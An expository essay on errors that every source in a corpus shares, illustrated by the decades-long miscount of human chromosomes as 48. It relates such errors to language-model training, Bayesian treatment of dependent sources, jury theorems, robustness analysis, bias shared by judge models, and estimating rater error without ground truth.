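# Detecting errors that every source in a training corpus shares

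## What a shared error is and how a language model inherits it

A shared error is a false claim that every source addressing the question asserts or takes for granted. People usually catch mistakes by comparing sources, but comparison exposes an error only where the sources differ. Historians and engineers have both met this problem. It also matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they get most of their information from an enormous collection of text called a training corpus. One of the best-documented shared errors concerns the number of chromosomes in a human cell.

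### The human chromosome count

Chromosomes are the threadlike bodies that carry a cell's genes. An ordinary human cell has 46 of them, but for about thirty years biologists believed it had 48.

The first researchers to count human chromosomes, in the 1890s, used tissue from corpses, often those of executed criminals, and mostly got counts of around 24. Kevles (1985) explains in *Human Chromosomes* that chromosomes clump together soon after a mammal's cells die, which makes the count too low. In 1912 the Belgian cytologist Hans de Winiwarter used fresh tissue from surgery and reported 47 chromosomes for men and 48 for women.

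Theophilus Painter, a zoologist at the University of Texas, counted human chromosomes in the testes of three men castrated at a state mental institution in Austin, where a former student of his practised medicine. He had the tissue in fixative within minutes. In 1921 he put the number between 45 and 48 and remarked in print that his clearest cells so far had shown only 46, as Balderman and Lichtman note in *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* (2011). That same year he told a colleague that his best counts gave 48, and he settled on 48 in his full paper of 1923. That figure matched de Winiwarter's number for women and allowed for both an X and a Y chromosome in men. The sperm-forming cells that should hold half the full set also appeared to hold 24. But according to Glass (1990), in *Theophilus Shickel Painter*, some cells seemed to show 48 and others 46, and Painter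 relied on his "best cell".

Painter's method made chromosomes hard to count. A blade cut the tissue into thin sections, which spread one nucleus over two or three slices, and the cytologist added up the chromosomes slice by slice. A chromosome cut by the blade could be counted twice. Whole chromosomes overlapped, and an L shape might be one bent chromosome or two straight ones. Tao-Chiuh Hsu, a cytologist who later saw one of the slides, could make no sense of it and was amazed that Painter had come so close. Accounts differ on where the two extra chromosomes came from. Carr (2020), in *Painter karyotype*, attributes them to a constriction that made one pair look like two. Glass wonders whether some of the patients really had extra chromosomes, but that would not explain why other people, using other tissue, also counted 48.

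At least 40 studies before 1956 agreed on a count of 48 human chromosomes, according to Ferguson-Smith's *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (2015). Leo Sachs went back to the question in 1952, also reported 48, and declared that "application of the correct technique has given the correct chromosome number", as quoted in Martin and Lynch's *Counting Things and People* (2009).

When chromosomes are crowded and overlap, the counter has to use judgment, and one who expects 48 can settle the unclear cases so that the total is 48. Martin and Lynch describe how counters could find reasons for these decisions in the methods they used. In a 1924 paper, apparently his study of monkeys rather than humans, Painter found a cell with fifty elements and attributed the excess to chromosomes that the blade had cut in two. He may well have been right, but counters who reached 48 had no reason to look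 for cut chromosomes.

Hsu's own work shows most plainly how the expected number influenced counts, because he had a better method. In 1952 he discovered that rinsing cells in a dilute ("hypotonic") salt solution made them swell and let the chromosomes drift apart. He later recalled that in many cells he had trouble getting the count to equal 48, but he still published 48. He counted 48 chromosomes in all four of his skin cells and in 91 of 124 spleen cells, and 46 in only 11 spleen cells. Two other researchers discovered the same treatment that year, and Ferguson-Smith notes that they miscounted too.

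The wrong total also made a correct count look mistaken. Women with Turner's syndrome typically have one X chromosome and no second sex chromosome, so their cells hold 45 chromosomes. In 1955 the London physician Paul Polani and a colleague looked at cells from three such women and seven other people, and counted 45 in one sample. Kevles writes that they distrusted the result partly because one missing chromosome would have left 47 if the normal total were 48.

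Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working at Lund in Sweden, corrected the count of 48 by combining four techniques. They grew lung cells from four embryos in culture, which gave them a steady supply of dividing cells. They used colchicine, a plant drug, to halt many of those cells at the stage of division where chromosomes are visible. One or two minutes in hypotonic solution spread the chromosomes out. They then squashed the cells flat under glass instead of slicing them, which left the chromosomes uncut and in one plane. They reported in *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956) that 261 of 265 cells had 46 chromosomes. They also mentioned three colleagues in Sweden who had abandoned a study of embryonic liver because they could not find all 48.

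The popular story that textbooks of the period printed photographs in which anyone could count 46 chromosomes, over captions that gave 48, is only partly documented. Tjio and Levan pointed to one photograph, taken by Hsu and printed in Cyril Darlington's book *The Facts of Life* (1953), and thought it fitted 46 better than 48. They added that the same was true of many earlier published photographs, but named none. Balderman and Lichtman state that the Darlington picture shows 46. Neither paper identifies a textbook with 46 visible chromosomes and a caption of 48. Some textbook pictures could not have exposed the error, because they were copies of Painter's drawings and a recount would only repeat his interpretation. One example, reproduced on the website Embryology, is a 1925 figure by the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan of a cell with 48 chromosomes, marked "After Painter".

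### Sources, cross-checking and independence

A *source* is anything that makes a claim we can compare with the claims of others, such as a document, a witness, a manuscript, a program or a model. *Cross-checking* means comparing the claims of sources without examining the thing they describe. A student in 1950 who looked up the chromosome number in six textbooks was cross-checking. A cytologist who put a cell under the microscope was, in principle, examining the cell itself. In practice, many of the 40 confirmations mixed the two, since the observers looked at real cells but used the published number to settle doubtful cases.

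Sources make *independent errors* if, once the truth is fixed, learning that one of them is wrong does not make it likelier that another is. In symbols, with the truth held fixed,

$$P(B \text{ is wrong} \mid A \text{ is wrong}) = P(B \text{ is wrong}).$$

Two clerks who each mistype a digit now and then make nearly independent errors. The errors of Painter and his successors were not independent, so anyone who had learned in 1935 that Painter's count of 48 human chromosomes was wrong would have had good reason to doubt every later count of 48 as well.

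Sources can share an error in what they claim even when contrary data have been published. Painter's remark about his clearest cells and Hsu's 11 spleen cells were both in print, but the accepted conclusion from the data was still 48 until Tjio and Levan.

By the spring of 1956, most sources still made the error, but some informed researchers no longer did. Students were still learning that humans have 48 chromosomes, but a reader who compared a textbook with Tjio and Levan's paper would have found a disagreement to look into. The reader could not have determined which source was right just by comparing them.

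Documents can contradict each other even when no version has a majority. Balderman and Lichtman give Tjio and Levan's result as 252 cells out of 256, but the original gives 261 out of 265, a mismatch anyone can see by comparing the two. Sources also disagree about the date of the discovery. Kevles writes that Tjio came to Lund in August 1955. Tjio claimed that he arrived in early December and made the crucial preparations at two in the morning on the 22nd or 23rd. Arnason (2006), in *50 years after*, consulted the laboratory's logbook, which puts Tjio's arrival on December 19 and suggests that he made his first conclusive preparations in early January 1956.

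An unsupported claim, however, is not necessarily an error. Lung cells from four embryos could not establish the chromosome number of humans in general, and Tjio and Levan declined to announce one until someone had carefully checked sperm-forming cells. The general claim was still true, and Charles Ford and John Hamerton supplied the missing support later that year.

### Where shared errors come from

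A shared error arises most simply when many sources copy it from one. Glass writes that dozens of textbooks, including one of his own, perpetuated Painter's count of 48 human chromosomes. A textbook author who takes the number from Painter adds another source but no new observation. Errors spread through scientific citations in much the same way.

Sources that never copied from each other can still share an error if they use the same method or instrument. Chromosome counts from human corpses are a clear example. Counts near 24 agreed with the numbers that cytologists had found for other mammals, which must have looked like support. But chromosomes clump in dead tissue from any mammal, so the same flaw could have produced the agreement. Slicing the tissue created the opposite risk, counting too many, for everyone who used that method.

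A shared assumption is harder to find when nobody states it, because there is no sentence to check. The figure of 48 human chromosomes was in print and open to challenge, but researchers also followed an unstated rule that a count of 46 meant a bad preparation. Balderman and Lichtman note that several scientists had found 46 and presumed that their technique was at fault. As long as people followed the rule, they treated each new count of 46 as a mistake by the person who made it.

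Another example soon followed in the same field. Geneticists had assumed that the Y chromosome does not determine maleness in humans because it does not in fruit flies. Early in 1958 Ford and two colleagues examined cells from a man with Klinefelter's syndrome and found two X chromosomes and no Y. According to Kevles, this surprised no one. A year later Patricia Jacobs and John Strong published a case with two X chromosomes and a Y, showing that human maleness does depend on the Y.

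Every source may also omit the same fact. The corpus then need not contain a false sentence, so comparing documents line by line would not reveal the problem. For example, the researchers in the Swedish liver study had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes, but they had stopped work, so the count stayed out of the literature until Tjio and Levan mentioned it. Hypotonic treatment is a larger example. Ferguson-Smith writes that Russian researchers introduced it in 1934, 18 years before its use in the West, and he attributes the delay to poor communication and Stalin's purge of geneticists. A Western laboratory manual from 1950 could have been accurate in every line and still have omitted this crucial technique.

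### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the model passages from the corpus, checks what probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

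Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, which for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token in the text. Suppose we train a model on a library of texts published through 1955, in which every sentence giving the human chromosome number gives 48, and treat the number as one token. A model that puts a probability of 0.99 on 48 has a loss of about 0.01 on that token. A model that puts 0.99 on 46 and 0.01 on 48 has a loss of about 4.6. Training pushes the second model toward the first, even though 46 is the correct number.

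If one sentence in ten gave 46, and nothing in the surrounding text hinted at which number was coming, the best score would go to a model that put 0.1 on 46. More generally, if $q(x)$ is the share of cases in which token $x$ follows a given context in the corpus, the average loss

$$-\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x)$$

is smallest when $p(x) = q(x)$ for every token. The contents of an actual cell appear nowhere in the formula. For a fact that every source omits, there is not even a token to score.

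To predict text well, a model must learn regularities that run through many documents, and many of these reflect how the world works. Most of what people write about everyday matters is true, so a model that matches the corpus usually matches the world too. But when the whole corpus gets a question wrong, the loss is lower if the model gives the corpus's answer than if it gives the correct one.

In a later stage, called training from feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers train it further to make the preferred kind more likely. Often a second model, trained on such comparisons, does most of the grading. Feedback adds judgements that were not in the corpus, but the people judging may have learned from the same books. For example, a biologist grading answers in 1955 would have marked 46 as the wrong number of human chromosomes.

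Tools give the model new input while it works. A search engine returns more documents, which may repeat what the corpus already contained. A program that the model writes and runs returns the result of a computation, and a laboratory instrument can return a reading that no author has written down. Program results and instrument readings are *outside evidence*, meaning that their content does not depend on the claims in the corpus.

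Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of software, an automatic check accepts or rejects each one, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. If the check runs the software, the reward depends on how the software behaves. But if the check compares the model's answer with a key, training also rewards the model for matching any errors in the key. For example, the key to a biology quiz in 1955 would have given the number of human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46.

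## How much agreement counts when sources depend on each other

At least 40 studies agreed that humans have 48 chromosomes, but they supported the claim far less than 40 independent observations would have. How much less depends on how the sources are connected, and one can calculate it with a few assumptions.

### What agreement does to the odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, becomes a simple multiplication when written in odds:

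$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

If a source has an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, it asserts a claim with probability 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false. One source's assertion therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. If the sources make independent errors, five that agree multiply the odds by $4^5 = 1{,}024$, and a reader who started at even odds should be more than 99.9% sure. But if four of the five copied the fifth, their agreement was guaranteed, so the five together multiply the odds by only 4 and the reader should be only 80% sure.

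Readers seldom know which of these situations they are in. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all $k$ sources copy one root and a 90% chance that they are independent. The multiplier for a unanimous assertion is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8^k}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.2^k}.$$

| Agreeing sources | Certainly independent | Certainly copies | 10% chance of one root |
|---|---|---|---|
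| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 19.9 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4 | 8.8 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 4 | 4.5 |

A small chance of copying removes nearly all the value of the later sources and makes the multiplier fall after the fourth. Unanimity is evidence of copying, because ten copies always agree, while ten independent sources with 80% accuracy all give the right answer only about 11% of the time. If a reader starts at even odds on the claim, the probability of a common root rises from 10% to 14% after two sources agree, 25% after five and 51% after ten. As that probability approaches 100%, the multiplier falls toward 4, the value of the root alone.

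If nine of the ten sources assert the claim and one denies it, they cannot all be copies, and the multiplier rises to $4^9/4 = 65{,}536$. That figure depends on the all-or-nothing assumption. In practice, nine sources can copy one another while a tenth disagrees, or a copyist can make a mistake.

Unanimity is suspicious only when independent sources should have disagreed sometimes. If each source were right 99.9% of the time, the same 10% chance of copying would cap the multiplier at just under 10,000, and with a hundred sources it would still be above 9,000. It isn't suspicious that every atlas puts Paris in France. Chromosomes in sliced tissue, however, were hard enough to count that honest counters should have disagreed more often.

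### Line-ups and faulty machines

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. The model's error rates came from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. Witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time. They would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time if mistaken witnesses chose at random among six people. The model adds a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because nobody else in it fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

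If the odds of guilt start even, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and then declines. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks after five witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

In this model the probability of guilt eventually falls back to 50%, whereas copying never pushed the multiplier below 4. Copies still pass on the root's one observation, but a biased line-up of this kind gives no information about guilt. Gunn and colleagues note that if a failure only weakens the evidence, certainty falls for a while and later climbs toward 100%, because enough weak reports add up.

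"Too good to be true: when overwhelming evidence fails to convince" connects its result, that unanimous agreement can be a sign of shared bias, with a rule in the Talmud. Under that rule, the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all 23 judges had condemned. The rule makes statistical sense in the paper's model, but the strength of the bias was chosen arbitrarily, and the reason recorded in the Talmud is that the court should leave time to find new points for the defence.

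Gunn and colleagues give a more practical example from cryptography. Encryption software often has to check that a number is prime, and a common test wrongly passes a non-prime at most one time in four. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce the risk to $2^{-128}$. But a cosmic ray can flip a bit in the program's memory so that every repetition passes every number. They estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program that stays in memory for a month, which is more than $2^{80}$ times as large as $2^{-128}$. Running the test again on the same machine does not reduce this risk, but memory that corrects flipped bits does, because it acts on the common cause.

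### Jurors who hear the same evidence

The classic argument for trusting a large majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors' votes are independent once the truth is fixed, and each juror votes correctly with the same probability $p$ greater than one half, then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. The share of correct votes among $n$ jurors has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/n$, so by the law of large numbers it is almost certainly close to $p$ in a large jury, and therefore above one half. With $p = 0.8$, the majority is right about 94% of the time in a jury of five and about 99.6% of the time in a jury of fifteen.

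Jurors in a courtroom, however, all heard the same testimony rather than each witnessing the crime. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show why this violates Condorcet's first premise. If we know that a defendant is guilty and learn that ten jurors voted to acquit, the obvious explanation is that the evidence was misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too. Under Condorcet's premise, the ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

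In this model, the truth influences the votes only through the evidence. The votes are independent once the evidence is fixed, and each juror has a better than even chance of voting as an ideal observer of that evidence would. Even an ideal observer can be wrong, for instance if the wind has carried an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

The proof holds the evidence fixed and applies Condorcet's reasoning with the ideal verdict in place of the truth. As the jury grows, jurors' individual misreadings of the evidence tend to cancel out, and the probability that the majority reaches the ideal verdict approaches 1. Averaged over all the evidence that might have turned up, the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which adding jurors cannot change.

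The same limit applies to a unanimous verdict. Let $g$ be the prior probability of guilt, $a$ the probability that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and $b$ the probability that it points to guilt if the defendant is innocent. In the version where jurors read all evidence equally well, the probability of guilt after a unanimous conviction approaches

$$\frac{ga}{ga + (1-g)b}.$$

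With $g = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the limit is 90%, so a court that required 95% could not convict however many jurors agreed.

Unlike in the line-ups, more unanimity never lowers confidence in this model. Dietrich and List assume from the start that the jurors rely on the same evidence, so a unanimous vote gives no new reason to suspect a common cause. Agreement lowers confidence only if the reader was unsure whether the sources were connected and the agreement makes a connection more likely.

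Condorcet's jury theorem still doesn't apply if we hold the misleading evidence fixed. The votes become independent again, but each juror is then more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger jury is more likely to be wrong too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are fundamentally in tension in this way.

### The effective number of sources

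Sources are often partly dependent, neither copies nor fully independent. For numerical estimates, a short derivation shows how many independent sources they are worth. Suppose each of $k$ sources reports the true value plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $r$. The variance of the average report is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left(k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2\right) = \frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(k-1)r)}{k}.$$

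The average of $m$ independent sources would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of sources*:

$$m = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

If the correlation $r$ between $k$ sources is 0, they are worth $k$ independent sources, and if it is 1, they are worth only one. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7 independent ones. A hundred are worth about 3.3, which is close to $1/r$, the limit for any number of sources. Lowering the correlation to 0.05 would make the hundred sources worth 16.8. Past the first few sources, reducing the dependence between them usually helps more than adding sources.

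The formula assumes that all sources are equally accurate and equally correlated, that the reader takes a simple average, and that variance is the right measure of information. It also misses a constant bias that all sources share. If every instrument reads two units too high, the offset does not vary, so it adds nothing to $r$. If the remaining errors are uncorrelated, the formula counts every instrument as a full independent source, even though the average is still two units too high.

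The effective number is also not a count of independent witnesses to a yes-or-no claim. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of complete copying gives the errors a pairwise correlation of 0.1, so ten sources have an effective number of about 5.3. Treating them as 5.3 independent witnesses would give a multiplier of $4^{5.3}$, or roughly 1,500, but the correct multiplier for ten unanimous sources was 8.8. Pairwise correlation describes how often two sources err together, and different patterns of dependence can have the same $r$ but very different chances of an error that every source shares. Researchers can measure correlations between language models by testing them on questions with known answers, but those correlations alone do not determine how often all the models err together.

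### Whether varied evidence confirms better

In 2002 and 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a Bayesian model in which, as Claveau and Grenier recount, varied evidence does not always confirm a claim more strongly than evidence of one kind. This conflicts with what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence always confirms more strongly. The thesis seems to follow if agreement counts for less when sources depend on each other.

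Two positive readings from the same instrument can be stronger evidence than one from each of two separate instruments, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it ignores the facts and gives a positive reading at random 20% of the time. One positive reading multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by $0.36/0.16 = 2.25$, so positive readings from two separate instruments multiply them by about 5.1. Two positive readings from the same instrument multiply them by $0.232/0.032 = 7.25$. The repeated reading is stronger evidence because a random instrument would probably have given a different answer the second time, so the instrument is more likely to be reliable.

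The result in the example depends on how a bad instrument fails. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaces random sources with systematically biased ones, and the thesis holds again. Suppose a bad instrument is permanently stuck, with a 20% chance of being stuck on positive. A second reading from the same instrument then adds nothing, so the multiplier stays at 2.25, while two separate instruments still give 5.1. A shared error is much more like a stuck instrument than a random one, since a 1950 textbook consulted twice for the number of human chromosomes would have given the same wrong number both times.

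Claveau also found that when sources are partly independent, greater independence does not always strengthen confirmation, though this result depends on how one measures degrees of independence. Claveau and Grenier later found more cases where variety fails to help and concluded that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

Two pieces of evidence can each support a claim separately but count against it together. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The killer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while each trait is found in 40% of the others. Either clue alone raises the probability that the killer is from La Jolla to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared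 with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower it to one third. The hair and blood tests use unrelated methods, but this did not guarantee that their results were independent in the sense the calculation needs.

### How much independence is enough

Scientists often argue that a result is trustworthy because they obtained it in several different ways, a practice philosophers call robustness analysis. Richard Levins, a population biologist, defended it in 1966 for simplified mathematical models. He argued that if models with different false assumptions all lead to the same result, the result probably does not come from any one of those assumptions. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Wimsatt (1981) gave the general argument in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. If each of $n$ methods misleads with probability $p_0$, independently of the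 others, all of them mislead with probability $p_0^n$. Three independent methods that each mislead 10% of the time would all mislead in only one case in a thousand.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's models cannot be independent because they share a biological assumption by design. They also called comparing models a nonempirical form of confirmation, since it adds no observation of nature. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied that a result shared by many models can have some confirmation even without direct evidence.

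Another defence of agreement doesn't require independence. Schupbach (2018) argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that scientists' best cases of agreement never had it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. He tried pollen from other plants, then inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they all moved. These experiments shared nearly everything, from the liquid to the way Brown suspended the particles, so a single fault could easily have affected them all. They were valuable because each one ruled out another explanation. For example, the movement of powdered stone ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause.

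On this account, a new test adds support when the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts the same result again and a surviving rival strongly predicts a different one. Suppose the favoured hypothesis has a probability of 50%, the rival 40% and all other hypotheses together 10%. If the result eliminates the rival and was equally likely under the favoured hypothesis and the others, the probability of the favoured hypothesis rises to $0.5/0.6$, or about 83%. The gain depends mostly on how plausible the eliminated rival was.

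Schupbach extends the account to models, but Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that it fits models with incompatible assumptions. Either the assumptions matter, and the models cannot all be right for good reasons, or they do not matter, and the models were bound to agree, so their agreement rules nothing out. She compares the two cases to two rooms of people questioned about a murder. In the first room, only one person, whose identity is unknown, saw the crime. If several people there name the same suspect without colluding, that is still good evidence, because the witness may be among them. Schupbach's account cannot explain its value. In the second room, everybody has promised to give the same answer, so questioning a second person is useless, as is consulting a second textbook that copied Painter's number.

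Stegenga and Menon keep probabilistic independence as one legitimate standard but agree that complete independence is impossible, because any two methods will share some background theory. They consider this a problem only if the shared assumptions are doubtful. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, for example, but this doesn't make their agreement suspect, because wave optics is well established.

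In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a structure inside bacteria called the mesosome. They saw it with both light and electron microscopes and after several chemical treatments, but the evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing samples, and most scientists later concluded that the preparation had created the structure. But a conclusion can be true even when the evidence for it shares a weak point. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues offered six kinds of evidence that DNA transforms one type of bacterium into another. Critics fairly pointed out that all six relied on the same purified material, which might have contained traces of protein, but the conclusion was correct.

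So complete independence is neither attainable nor necessary. But this defence requires someone to know which shared assumptions are doubtful, and a shared error is often an assumption that nobody doubts. In the Bayesian example, a reader who gives no probability to a common root will use the multiplier of 1,024 for five sources even if the root exists. Schupbach's method has a similar limit, since researchers can design a test against a rival explanation only after someone has thought of it. Hsu's salt treatment, for example, made overlapping chromosomes a less likely explanation for the count of 48, but it did not test whether counters were seeing the number they expected.

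## What can be inferred without a correct answer to compare against

A reader in 1950 who doubted that humans have 48 chromosomes, but had no microscope, could still have studied the published sources more carefully. Statisticians have several methods for estimating how often sources are wrong without knowing any correct answers, and these work well under the right conditions. But there is a short argument that all of these methods are limited against an error that every source shares.

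### When truth and falsity would produce the same corpus

The argument applies to any procedure that reads a corpus and gives a verdict on a claim, whether it is a historian with a card index, a voting rule or a language model. It has three premises:

1. The procedure gets all its information about the claim from the corpus.
2. Given the same corpus, it reaches the same verdict, or reaches each verdict with the same probability.
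3. The corpus would have been the same whether the claim was true or false.

The procedure therefore treats the two cases alike, so if it always gives the same verdict, it is wrong in one of them. Randomizing the verdict does not help, because a procedure that answers "true" with probability $t$ is right with probability $t$ if the claim is true and $1-t$ if it is false. Raising $t$ makes it more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second by the same amount.

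The third premise makes the multiplier in Bayes' theorem exactly 1, so a reader who thought the claim 80% likely before reading the corpus should still think it 80% likely afterwards. The reader's judgment then depends on prior assumptions, such as that textbooks usually get numbers right. A reader who follows that assumption will be right about most claims, but it supports the mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes as strongly as it supports a correct number.

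The conclusion weakens gradually if the third premise is only nearly true. If the corpus is 1.1 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, a reader who starts out 50% confident in the claim should move to about 52%.

### When an error clashes with other records

The third premise is the easiest to challenge. It holds for six textbooks that all took their chromosome number from Painter, since they would have read the same if humans did have 48. It is much less plausible for the whole biological literature of 1955, which included Painter's remark about his clearest cells, Hsu's 11 spleen cells with 46 chromosomes, and the photograph in Darlington's book. Those records would probably have been different if the true number were 48.

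Contradictory records can reveal an error without showing which record is wrong. In Polani's work on Turner's syndrome, arithmetic was enough to show that a normal total of 48 chromosomes, a single missing chromosome and a count of 45 could not all be right. But Polani and his colleague doubted the 45 instead of the incorrect 48.

When two statements conflict, a reader has to judge which is more likely to be mistaken, and that takes some knowledge of how the mistakes arise. Editors of ancient texts make the same kind of judgement when they correct a word that appears in every manuscript but breaks the metre. Readers can also only find a conflict if both statements were published. Cytologists who saw 46 chromosomes and blamed their technique kept those counts out of the literature, which left less evidence there against the accepted count of 48.

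### Judges with a common bias

Developers often use language models to grade the answers of other models, and may average the scores of several judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a version of the impossibility argument for these panels. They treat each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Adding any amount $h$ to the quality and subtracting $h$ from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Scores of 8, 8 and 9 could mean a quality of 8 with errors of 0, 0 and 1, or a quality of 5 with errors of 3, 3 and 4. Because $h$ can differ from one answer to the next, the scores alone can't show which answer is best or how good the answers are overall.

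Disagreement between judges measures only the part of the error that they do not share. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part $c$ plus a separate part $u$, all independent of one another. With $J$ judges, the error of the average score has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},$$

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, is

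$$\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement among judges does not reflect the error they all share. Suppose five judges have a shared error with variance 4, and each also has an independent error with variance 1. Their expected disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance from their average, is 0.8, and the variance of their average error is 4.2. Another five judges with no shared error and an independent error variance of 10 disagree ten times as much, but the variance of their average error is 2.

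Shared error does more damage when a program generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, because the program tends to select answers that all the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that, under their assumptions about the errors, the expected overrating grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises that part of their bound by about 73%.

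Their proof leaves two ways to identify the shared error: an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the judges. An outside measure has its own errors, which look exactly like an error that all the judges share because they change the difference between each judge's score and the measure by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge. *CARE* (2026) instead makes further assumptions about the judges, which let it infer hidden quality and hidden biases from how the judges' scores depend on one another. It proves that this works without correct answers when the judges fit its model.

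### Estimating error rates from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of individual observers who compile patient records, without knowing the true facts about the patients. Researchers have since applied the idea to many other kinds of rating, including labels from online workers and verdicts from language models.

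The model has two sets of unknowns, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out clearly. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of items that truly belong to category $k$, and let $\theta_{j,k,l}$ be the probability that rater $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. If $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer on item $i$, the probability of all the answers is

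$$\prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}.$$

Dawid and Skene's algorithm searches for the values that make the observed answers most probable. It starts with a guess at the true category of each item, perhaps from a majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates as if that guess were right. Then it guesses the categories again, giving more weight to the raters who now seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

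A simplified example with invented numbers shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Three raters answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, whichever answer is correct, and make independent errors. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree on $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of the questions. The first and third agree on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Let $s = 2a - 1$ for a rater with accuracy $a$, and let $c = 2A - 1$ for a pair that agrees at rate $A$. A little algebra gives $c_{12} = s_1 s_2$, and similarly for the other pairs, so

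$$s_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

Therefore $s_1$ is 0.8 and the first rater's accuracy is 90%, which the calculation recovers without a single correct answer.

But $s_1$ could also be $-0.8$. Raters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree just as often, because swapping "yes" and "no" in the answer key turns every correct answer into a mistake without changing any votes. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) notes that Dawid and Skene's model has this ambiguity for any number of categories. The usual remedy is to assume that raters do better than chance. Pullin and colleagues' software starts from a weak assumption that each rater is right about 60% of the time.

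The other essential assumption is that the raters' errors are independent given the correct answer, which is why the formula multiplies their probabilities together. Suppose the three raters behave as before on 80% of the questions, but all give the same wrong answer on the remaining 20%. Their actual accuracies fall to 72%, 64% and 56%, but because they agree more often, the estimates rise to 91%, 85% and 78%. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, independent raters with those inflated accuracies would produce exactly the same pattern of votes, so adding more questions could not reveal the mistake.

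Medical researchers often have to evaluate diagnostic tests without a perfect test to compare them with. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that different tests often work in similar ways, for example by measuring the same substance in the body. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming that tests err independently biased the estimates of their accuracy, but the estimates were still much better than those made by treating one imperfect test as the truth.

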